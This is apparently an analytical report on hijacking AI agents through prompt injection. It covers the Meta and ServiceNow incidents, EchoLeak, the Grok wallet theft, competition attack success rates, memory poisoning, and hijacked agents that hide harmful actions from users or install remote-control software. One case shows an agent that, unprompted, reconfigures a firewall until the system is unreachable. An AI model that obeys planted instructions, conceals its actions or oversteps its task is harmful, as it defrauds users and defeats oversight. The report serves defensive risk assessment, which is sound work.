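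In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier says he thinks the agent itself is the problem. He argues that Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but that there are many others and nobody can block them as a class. He concludes that chatbots based on language models are "not trustworthy enough for this application". Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, similarly told Krebs that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. If they are right, Meta should remove the assistant from account recovery, because repairing one check would leave it open to other tricks.

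The published videos are weak evidence for this view because they show hardly any trickery. The attacker pretended to own the account and made a plain request of the kind the tool was built to handle, without planting an instruction or persuading the model to break a rule. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, thought the case hardly qualified as an example of it. A later attack might qualify. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) repeats a report of a second method that used hidden characters to manipulate the assistant. That would be a failure of the model in Schneier's sense, but the report came from a single security site.

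Human support is also less reliable than some of the coverage assumed. The Next Web wrote that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing the address. But in 2025, the cleaning products company Clorox sued its help desk contractor, Cognizant, alleging that Cognizant's staff had given a hacker new passwords over the phone without checking who he was. Cognizant denied responsibility for the resulting breach.

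Meta's explanation makes the case an ordinary software fault. If that is right, a web form connected to the same code would have sent the same links to the same strangers, and no improvement to the model would have prevented it. The simplicity of the attackers' request supports this explanation, as does the legal risk a company takes if it misleads an attorney general. But Meta wants to relaunch the tool, so it has a reason to clear it of blame, and its letter contains no code or logs that would let an outsider check. Saying the tool worked "as intended" is also an awkward defence, because it implies that Meta meant the tool to take an email address from a stranger and pass it on, relying entirely on other software to reject it.

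Willison blames the design, which let a support bot "fast-forward" through the whole recovery process. On this view, the check should not have depended on the agent at all. The service that sends reset links should refuse any address not on file, whichever program makes the request and whatever the customer has told it. A commenter on Schneier's post proposed the same rule and added that the AI should have no direct access to the reset tokens, so that it couldn't issue a valid one even if the first safeguard failed.

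The design explanation is the most convincing because it holds whether the press or Meta is right about the details. If the assistant was supposed to judge who owned an account, Meta gave a security check to a model that could not reliably perform it. If other software was supposed to do the check, Meta put it in the right place but did not make sure it worked. In both cases, a working check in the reset service would have stopped all the resets Meta described. The assistant was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, but it had authority over millions of accounts.

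Meta has promised to relaunch the tool only after adding a check that verifies email addresses against existing account information before any reset. It is also reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. A week after the letter, it told users that it had fixed the bug.

The repair would also lock out some legitimate users, so Schneier's objection still partly holds. Suppose a woman registered her Instagram account years ago with an email address at a former employer. A strict check will reject her along with the thieves. Meta could use other fixed checks, such as sending a code to a phone number on file, or sending a warning to the old address and waiting several days for its owner to object. If she has lost her phone too, and nobody reads the old address, somebody has to decide whether to believe her. A model that decides from a conversation can be talked into the wrong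 answer, and there will be no database record to check that answer against. Those cases should be refused or sent to a person, even though people make the same mistake, as Clorox alleges.

Removing people from the process may also have delayed the discovery. Users who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about the problem. A support clerk who kept hearing the same complaint might have alerted somebody.

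### The ServiceNow flaw

In January 2026 the security company AppOmni disclosed a second case, a flaw in ServiceNow's chat assistant and the AI agents connected to it that an outsider could exploit without any persuasion. An outsider who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee without the password or second proof of identity that the company normally demanded. If the employee was an administrator, the outsider could direct an agent to create a new account with full administrative rights. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

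Organisations use ServiceNow to manage staff requests, equipment and personnel matters, and often connect it to their other systems. An intruder with administrative rights could read anything the organisation kept there and possibly reach those other systems too. The flaw was ordinary. The software accepted an email address as proof of identity, which is close to what happened at Meta. The agents made the flaw more dangerous because they could take powerful actions at an impostor's request. They did not need to malfunction, because the orders appeared to come from a genuine administrator.

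ServiceNow had fixed the flaw on most of the systems it hosts by the end of October 2025, over two months before the disclosure, and it supplied updates to customers who run the software themselves. It knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw. This is only partly reassuring, because an intruder would have appeared in the logs as the employee they were impersonating. The update also doesn't remove any account an intruder created before it was installed. A customer who wants to be sure has to check who created each administrator account, and why.

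## How often agents can be hijacked

Exploiting the ServiceNow flaw took no skill at manipulating language models, and the Instagram thieves apparently needed very little. When the surrounding software does its checks properly, an attacker has to manipulate the model itself. Researchers measure how often that works by attacking agents in simulated workplaces. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants.

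### Early tests

In January 2025, CAISI published tests of an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting hijacking. The agent did simulated office tasks from AgentDojo, an open-source test built at ETH Zurich. The strongest previously known attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the best of them worked 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging.

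The first large set of figures came from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK institute in March and April 2025, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model eventually failed at everything the organisers tested. Indirect attacks are planted in material the agent reads, as they could be in a stranger's referral letter to a hospital. They succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed straight into the conversation.

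The overall rate was 12.7% of sessions but only 3.4% of attempts (62,000 of 1.8 million), apparently because a session could contain several attempts. Rates from different tests can differ this much just because researchers use different denominators.

### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan's next large competition covered only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, competing for a share of $40,000. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools for work such as healthcare, finance and shopping, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operated a computer through its screen.

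In each scenario, a user had given the agent an ordinary task, and the participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page. The participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, and a program checked whether it did. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the agent's final answer, and the attack counted only if that answer gave the user no sign of what had happened.

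By that standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3.2%. Attempts succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four were a pilot) and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that every model was hijacked at least once and that the models differed sharply, so an institution can reduce its risk by choosing its model carefully.

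A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the link between science scores and resistance was weak and could have been chance. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more.

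Attacks on agents with tools, the kind banks and hospitals mostly use, succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. Part of the difference may come from the test, because the organisers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, which may have looked more like the material developers use in safety training.

The rules favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing anything, they knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked for the developers' protective filters to be turned off. Most models also ran without extended reasoning, which seemed to help the one model tested with and without it resist attacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. An attacker who can build up to the harmful action over several exchanges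 might succeed more often.

### Attacks the user cannot see

In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The hijacked assistant marked a message about an important contract deadline as read and left it out of an otherwise normal summary, so the user would not have found out until the deadline passed.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its final answer also met the organisers' conditions about 53% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was about 24%. The conditions always included hiding the attack, and some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation.

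These shares also mean that the headline rates understate how often agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, since 53% of 16% gives the published 8.5%. The same arithmetic puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 2%, four times its headline rate. A bank would care about the higher figure, because it loses money on a fraudulent transfer whether or not the agent admits to making it.

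The concealment shares are probably somewhat too high. Participants saw the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, so they had little reason to submit one that the answer revealed. However, real attackers can also discard clumsy attacks if they have somewhere to practise.

Concealment also makes it harder to know how many hijackings have already happened. The user is the person most likely to notice when an agent does something odd, but often sees only its final answer. The agent's record of tool calls contains the harmful action, but Dziemian and colleagues think such records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

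### How far resistance has improved

Newer models resist hijacking much better. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), and Digital Applied (2026), an agency that took its numbers from Anthropic's system card. The first two rows give the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, and the last row gives an attack success rate. The rows come from different tests, so they show improvement within each company but can't be used to rank the companies.

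| Test | Attempts per scenario | Earlier model | Newer model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks saved from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions | 15 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | OpenAI |
| New attacks by an automated attacker | Up to 320 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 90% | Gemini 4 Argon: 34% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 200 | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% | Digital Applied |

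In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded against its models fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly an eighteenfold drop. But OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red, the same automated attacker it used in these tests. The improvement was closer to threefold against Gray Swan's attacks, which came from outside the company.

Old attacks have almost stopped working on the best models. In 2025, Zou and colleagues replayed the competition's best attacks as a benchmark and found that most agents failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. On 19 scenarios from that benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and its failure rate was still close to zero after 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the model's system card. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the model's successor,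 Mythos 5, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

Recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time against attacks saved from Gray Swan's competition. To test whether this meant the problem was solved, Kurakin and colleagues had an automated attacker, running on Gemini 4 Argon, develop new attacks in 100 fresh scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in 87 of the scenarios, but withstood the attacker's full budget of up to 320 attempts in only 66.

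The attacker's goals in this test were unrelated to the user's request and usually harmless, such as logging somebody's vital signs during a tutoring task. The researchers chose them so that a model couldn't pass just by detecting dangerous actions. A model might be more likely to refuse to send a customer's savings to a stranger, so 34% may overstate the risk for plainly harmful actions. It may be about right for actions that look routine, as a lot of fraud does.

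The results also depended heavily on which model ran the attack. When weaker Gemini models ran it, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario. Gemini 3.7 Flash held out in 82% of scenarios against an attacker running on the same model, but in only 31% against one running on Gemini 4 Argon. An agent that a bank leaves unchanged for a year may therefore become much easier to hijack as attackers get stronger models.

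Many institutions won't use the best models. A hospital might prefer an open-weight model, which it can run on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere. The three open-weight models that Kurakin and colleagues tested, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted the full attack budget in just 1% of scenarios. *INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark that includes many older models, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, and that newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 failed 26.3% of the time, and the smaller GPT-5-Nano failed 8.4% of the time.

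### A score of zero

An agent can get a perfect score on a security test and still be vulnerable to hijacking. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test a mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, that replaces many requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

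Both results can be correct. If the 720 runs were independent, zero successes would rule out a true success rate above about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the firm ran each scenario ten times, and runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. If they always did, the firm would in effect have only 72 results, and the limit would be about 4%. Both limits apply only to the kinds of attack the firm tried.

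### Why a low rate is not a low risk

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the 0.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, that chance is about 39% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 1,000.

The formula also shows how many more attempts an attacker needs against a better model. For an even chance of at least one success, the attacker would need eight attempts at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, 139 at 0.5% and 330 at GPT-6 Astra's 0.21%. Having to make 330 attempts is a serious obstacle if a skilled person must write something new for each one, but it may not be if a program writes and sends them.

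### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula overstates the danger when an attacker repeats the same attack. CAISI tried attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, success would have been almost certain by the sixth. The formula fails because the average combines easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose attacks on half of an agent's tasks succeed 1% of the time and attacks on the other half never succeed. The average is 0.5%, for which the formula gives a 39% chance of success after 100 attempts. The actual chance on a randomly chosen task is 32%, and it can never exceed 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

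VentureBeat's report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern more clearly. When the agent operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single hijacking attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% after 24 attempts, but the actual figure was only 78.6% after 200. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

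Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect. Gemini 4 Argon failed in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. If later attempts had been no better than earlier ones, it should have failed in about 26% within 320 attempts, but it failed in 34%. With only 100 scenarios, chance could explain some of the gap, although an attacker that sees why an attempt didn't work should improve. Participants in the 2026 competition also kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that they were running out of ideas.

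Attackers can also practise elsewhere, which is a more serious problem for banks and hospitals. Anyone can rent access to a commercial model, build a rough copy of a bank's agent and fail 500 times in private. The bank then sees only the attack that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. For a well-prepared attacker, the chance of success on the first real attempt could therefore be much closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

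The attacker doesn't need to know which model the bank uses. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who can beat the strongest model therefore has a fair chance against whichever one the bank has chosen. But the bank's agent has its own instructions, tools and filters, which the attacker's copy won't match exactly, so an attack that depends on a wrong guess about them may fail.

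Outside a competition, attackers may also get far fewer attempts. Participants in Gray Swan's competition saw the agent's response immediately, while someone who emails a hospital may never learn whether an agent opened the message. A failed attempt can expose the attacker. An agent that recognises an attack may warn its user, and the hospital can then block the sender and search for similar messages. Someone who types suspicious requests into a bank's support agent does so from an account in their own name, unless they have stolen one.

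Such limits depend on someone noticing the failed attacks. If an agent ignores a planted instruction without reporting it, the attacker can send another. Attackers can also spread their attempts over hundreds of institutions, so that no institution sees more than a few.

### What competitions do not measure

Competitions cannot show how many people are trying to hijack agents for gain. The 50 most active participants in 2026 accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the published rates mostly reflect the results of a small group of enthusiasts. A criminal gang may be more patient if there is more to steal, or may find it easier to phone the help desk, as the hacker in the Clorox case allegedly did.

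Most tests also leave out the defences around a deployed agent. The available evidence suggests that developers' filters stop some attacks but not all. Safeguards reduced the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service, with all of Google's defences running, and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. None of these figures include controls that a bank can add itself, such as a payment limit.

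Nobody reliably knows how often agents are hijacked in practice. Working that out would require the number of attempts and the number of successful attacks, many of which the victims may not have noticed. Meta took 44 days to notice thousands of password resets that had passed through its own systems, and a hijacked agent that makes one plausible payment leaves much less evidence.

The unmeasured frequency of attacks can matter more than their measured success rate. Suppose a hospital's agent reads 500,000 documents a year and each attack has a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the others. If one document in 100,000 contains an attack, the agent reads five attacks a year, and the chance of a hijacking is about 2.5%. If one in 1,000 does, it reads 500, and the chance is about 92%. A hospital could estimate how common attacks are by searching a sample of its incoming documents for planted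 instructions, although it would miss the best-disguised ones.

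## What a hijacked agent can do

A hijacked agent can do six kinds of damage. For some, the evidence includes a real incident in which somebody lost money or an account. For others, the evidence is disclosed flaws, which researchers demonstrated in a working product and reported to its maker, or laboratory tests on systems the researchers ran themselves.

| Harm | Finance | Healthcare | Identity services | Evidence |
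|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing data | Statements and balances | Diagnoses and notes | Identity documents | Disclosed flaws |
| Paying or approving | Transfers, invoices | False claims | A false identity check | Real incident (payments only) |
| Changing access | A new user on a company's account | Charts opened to an outsider | Reset passwords, new administrators | Real incident, though Meta blames other software |
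| Altering records | A supplier's bank details | A deleted allergy | The address on file | Laboratory tests |
| Persisting | A small transfer every week | Copies of each new referral | A deleted account that comes back | Laboratory tests |
| Disrupting or running up costs | Stalled payments | Cancelled clinics | Users locked out | Laboratory tests |

### Why the logs look normal

A log usually records which account acted, what it did and when. Suppose a planted message leads the online shop's agent to refund an order that nobody complained about. The log shows the agent's usual account making a $60 refund, as it does many times a day. The credential is valid and the agent is allowed to make refunds. Only the reason for this refund is wrong, and the log doesn't record it.

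Shared accounts make the logs even less useful. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that query databases and write reports. They point out that many such agents connect to the database through one account for all users. That account can read far more data than most of the users are allowed to see. Because every user's queries come through the same account, the database log may not show whose session an attacker used to leak data.

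Some hijackings leave odd entries in the agent's logs. An agent that summarises invoices has no reason to install software on its computer, and an administrator who saw it do so would probably investigate. Hijackings are harder to spot when the hijacker wants the agent to do something it already does every day.

### Disclosing data

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, lists three conditions for a leak: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way for data to leave. The third is easy to overlook because it does not have to be a tool for sending data.

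EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented example. Copilot is a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's files. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that one email from a stranger could make Copilot leak the contents of those emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The employee didn't have to open the email. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email, followed its hidden instructions and put confidential details in its answer in a form that made other software send them to the attacker. Copilot could not send email by itself, so a list of its tools would not have revealed this route.

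The data at risk included the employee's emails and any internal files the employee could open. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* also lists information from earlier chats with the assistant. The employee would have seen an ordinary answer with, at most, what looked like a broken image or link.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The two companies published the details on 11 June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Its statement is better evidence than a lack of complaints would be, because the stolen data would have passed through one of Microsoft's own services, while victims had almost nothing to notice.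 But Microsoft also had an interest in reassuring customers.

A related flaw, ShadowLeak, would have been even harder for a victim's employer to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a planted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail account and send out what it found. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the leak might not have appeared in any record on the user's computer or the company's network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it. The disclosure does not show that criminals ever used it.

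An agent that asks permission before acting gives the user a chance to notice a hijack. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that let another browser extension make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. The researchers rated the flaw's severity as high by default, but critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking, because it could then read their data without alerting them. Fixing EchoLeak did not end this kind of flaw. *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (SC Media, 2026) reports new leaks from Copilot and from Grok, xAI's chatbot, in August 2026.

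An agent can also disclose a secret without opening a forbidden record. Wang and colleagues describe a tax database in which the North region has only one taxpayer. Somebody asks the agent for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North. If the answers are $50,000,000 and $49,988,000, that taxpayer paid $12,000. Each question is allowed on its own, so a system that checks them one at a time allows both. The four open-source agents in the study disclosed protected data in response to such sequences in 8% to 44% of tests.

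Nobody can undo a disclosure. A bank can issue a new card number, but a patient's diagnosis stays the same.

### Paying and approving

An attacker who hijacks an agent that can send money can use it to steal. In May 2026 somebody used two connected AI systems to take cryptocurrency worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest account of how the theft unfolded.

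Bankr, a service that carries out written requests to move cryptocurrency, automatically creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it. Grok had one because it posts on X. The attacker reportedly began by giving Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which widened the range of transfers the wallet could make. A disguised message then led Grok to post a reply containing a payment instruction. Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens.

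The thief never had the wallet's private key. Grok's reply came from Grok's account, and Bankr's bot could move the money, so every technical check on the payment would have passed. The gift also let an outsider extend what the agent could do, so an institution can't assume that an agent's powers are the same as when somebody last reviewed them.

An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored replies from Grok for this reason, but the developers left that protection out when they rewrote the software. They added a stronger version after the theft.

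Victims usually notice a payment once they see a statement, and here the bot announced the transfer in public. Recovering the money can be harder. A customer can dispute a card payment, and a bank can sometimes recall a transfer if it acts quickly, but nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer without the recipient's cooperation. Bankr's founder said the attacker had returned 80% of the funds. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, a DRB community group replied that he offered to do so only after its members had obtained his personal details. The remaining 20% was worth about $35,000 at the time. If the attacker had hidden his identity better, he might have kept everything.

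Some attackers target agents in general. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. This shows that attackers are trying this, but not how often they succeed.

The wallet theft is evidence about payments, but a hijacked agent's approvals may be harder to catch. Suppose the agent approves an $8,000 invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist. The accounts department pays it the next day through the normal process, and the records show an approved invoice followed by a correct payment. The company might find out only when somebody asks what it bought. It can easily cancel the approval before the payment goes out, but after that it has to recover the money from the supposed supplier.

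### Changing who has access

To change who has access to an account or system, an agent needs administrative permissions, such as the right to reset passwords or create accounts. Meta's support tool had permission to reset passwords when it sent strangers reset links for Instagram accounts. That makes the case a real incident of changed access, even if the fault was in other software, as Meta says.

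The victim's chance of noticing depends on what the agent changes. People whose passwords no longer work find out the next time they try to log in, but a new administrator account can go unnoticed for months because it doesn't inconvenience anyone. The company can reverse either change within minutes of finding it.

In a laboratory test, Wang and colleagues planted text in a database claiming that the current user or task had wider access than it really had. The open-source agents acted on the claim and used their wider database rights in 24% to 56% of tests. Two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, never did. The attack worked without changing anyone's permissions in the directory, because the agents already had the wider rights and relied on what they read to decide when to use them. Limiting an agent's account to the real user's rights would have made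 the false claim useless.

### Altering records

An agent with write access can corrupt the data it works on. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes an attack on an agent built with AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. In Zenity's account, a malicious outside tool planted an instruction in the agent's long-term memory to encrypt whatever it wrote to the company's customer database. The agent then encrypted new customer records every time somebody used it. Zenity built the demonstration itself and sells protection for such agents.

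Staff would quickly notice that the records were unreadable, but a backup might not help, because the agent encrypted the records as it wrote them and the database never held a readable version. To recover the information, the company would need the key or another copy, such as the customers' original enquiries.

Small, plausible changes, such as deleting an allergy from a patient's chart, are more dangerous than obvious ones because people act on the record before anyone suspects an error.

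An attacker can sometimes get a similar result without changing the true records. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an attacker adds a file containing a false rule that analysts should multiply all revenue by 1.5. The database is still correct, but the agent follows the file and reports inflated revenue. In tests where a planted document contradicted the database, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against Databricks and 84% against BigQuery. The bank's staff would see a tidy report with a wrong number in it. They could remove the file and run the analysis again, but by then somebody may have made a loan based on the first report.

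### Persisting after the attack

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. If an attacker gets a false instruction into those notes, the instruction can affect the agent long after the email or web page that carried it is gone. This attack uses the agent's ability to write to its own memory, which a company may never have thought of as a permission.

In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe planting an invented rule in the memory of OpenClaw, a widely discussed open-source agent. In later sessions, the agent cited the rule when it refused harmless requests. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes work by the security company Forcepoint in which an agent took hidden text on a web page as fact and relied on it weeks later in unrelated tasks.

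The delay makes the cause hard to trace. An agent may behave strangely in March because of a page it read in February. Restarting the agent doesn't remove the false note, because the agent reloads its memory at startup. Once somebody finds the note, they can delete it in seconds.

Scheduled tasks last even longer, since the computer carries them out whether or not the agent is running. To create one, an agent needs permission to run commands, which also lets a hijacker install ordinary malware and stop depending on the agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) on 18 models current in July 2025, in agents that could use a command line. A poisoned document got 15 of them to install software that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The attack was designed so that the user would still receive the expected answer and see no sign that anything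 else had happened. Those models are now old, but a successful takeover has much the same consequences with a new one. The owner has to rebuild the computer and replace every credential stored on it.

### Disrupting services and running up costs

A hijacker who can't steal or change anything can still waste the institution's time and money, which takes almost no authority. For example, an agent allowed to run database queries can run one that is far too large without breaking any rule.

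In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a request led an agent called LAMBDA to combine every row of one table with every row of another. Each table had 13.8 million rows, so there were about 190 trillion combinations. LAMBDA could not cancel a query once it had started, and it stopped responding for 30 minutes. Successful attacks of this type took LAMBDA an average of 46 times as long as normal work on the same database. Databricks resisted almost every attempt to hijack it, but about four out of five attempts to draw it into endless searching succeeded.

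Deng and colleagues also got OpenClaw to run a chain of commands that used up all of its computer's processing capacity. Another of their cases involved no attacker. A user asked for a basic security check, and the agent, with a sensible justification for each step, went on to change the firewall and restart services until nobody could reach the system.

Users notice disruption sooner than any of the other harms, because the service slows down or stops. Administrators can usually end it by shutting the agent down and reversing its changes, but the institution must still pay for the computing time. If the service keeps working and only the cost rises, the institution may not notice until the bill arrives.

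### How far hijacks reached in a test of data analysis agents

Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks worked and, unusually, how far the successful ones got. They tried six hijacking techniques on four open-source data analysis agents, running 150 cases on each agent, 25 per technique. The databases came from business fields such as finance and online retail.

Their definition of hijacking covers more than an outsider taking over an agent. In three of the techniques, the attacker plants text in the data. In the other three, a malicious or compromised user sends the agent requests, for example so many that it loses track of its security rules.

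For each case, the researchers recorded the furthest point any unauthorised effect reached, on a scale from BR0 to BR4 (BR stands for blast radius). The percentages below are out of each system's 150 cases.

| Level | Furthest effect | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze | LAMBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR0 | None: the attack was blocked | 76.0% | 59.3% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| BR1 | A single response | 6.7% | 10.7% | 3.3% | 12.7% |
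| BR2 | The rest of the session | 8.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| BR3 | The container or sandbox the agent runs in | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BR4 | The host computer, the network or files outside the agent's workspace | 9.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 4.7% |

Of the 600 attacks, 413 had no effect. About half of the other 187 reached BR2, meaning the agent took the attacker's instruction into its plan or memory and kept following it in later turns. Only 25 reached BR4. Wang and colleagues consider these attacks the most serious because they could create scheduled tasks that kept repeating the attacker's chosen actions.

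DataInterpreter's results show why a bank should look at both how many attacks succeed and how far they get. Attacks on it failed 76% of the time, largely because it often couldn't connect to the database and so never received the planted text. Of the 36 successful attacks, 14 got onto the host computer. A later version that connected more reliably could be the most dangerous of the four.

Isolation seems to have limited how far attacks went. DB-GPT runs the code it writes inside a container, a closed-off compartment with limited access to the rest of the computer. Attacks succeeded against DB-GPT more often than against any other system, in 61 cases out of 150. Seventeen of these got as far as the container, but none reached the host. In the other three systems, every attack that got beyond the session reached the host. This is the pattern a working container should produce, but the four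 systems also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not run DB-GPT without its container for comparison.

The container had no effect on the remaining 44 successes, which stayed within a response or a session. DB-GPT needs the database, so isolating it from the host doesn't stop it from answering the wrong person. A container may also offer little protection if the agent keeps a powerful credential inside it. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a flaw that let anyone chatting with one public agent on AgentCore obtain that agent's credentials and use them to reach every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region.

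Changing the model reduced how often attacks succeeded. DB-GPT originally ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and 41% of the hijacking attempts succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, between 21% and 23% did. The commercial services did better still when the researchers tested them in May 2026. Only one of 150 attempts succeeded against Databricks, and 18 of 125 succeeded against BigQuery, which supports fewer functions. The researchers could not assign BR levels to those 19 successes because neither service exposes the necessary records.

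The BR scale is ordinal: it ranks outcomes without measuring the distance between them, so BR4 is not twice as bad as BR2, and an average level would be meaningless. The scale also doesn't measure loss. A response that lists 10,000 patients' diagnoses counts as BR1 if its effects stop there, while an escape onto a spare computer with nothing on it counts as BR4. A hospital could use the levels to compare how well two products confine an attack, but to estimate the loss from an attack, it would have to know what data and powers each agent has.

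## Whether permissions and monitoring limit the damage

A hijacker can do nothing beyond the owner's list of an agent's data and powers if that list is complete and the software enforcing it works. A stranger's gift widened the transfers that Grok's wallet could make, so the list for that wallet went out of date. At Meta, the enforcement failed because a check on email addresses did not work, according to the company.

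Even a complete and well-enforced list may allow a great deal of damage. In the refund example, the online shop's agent never exceeded its permissions, which still covered $3 million in refunds. An institution therefore also needs to limit what an agent can do with the permissions it keeps, and notice when it misuses them.

### Read-only access

Read-only access is the easiest limit to verify, because a bank can see from a connection's list of functions that it offers no transfers.

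The limit does not stop leaks. EchoLeak got data out of an assistant that could not send email. An institution can make leaks smaller by also capping how much an agent reads. If a hospital's agent prepares 30 discharge letters a day, a limit of 50 charts a day would stop a hijacker from copying the records of 200,000 patients. But it would not stop the hijacker from copying one particular chart, such as a celebrity's.

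### Caps on amounts and rates

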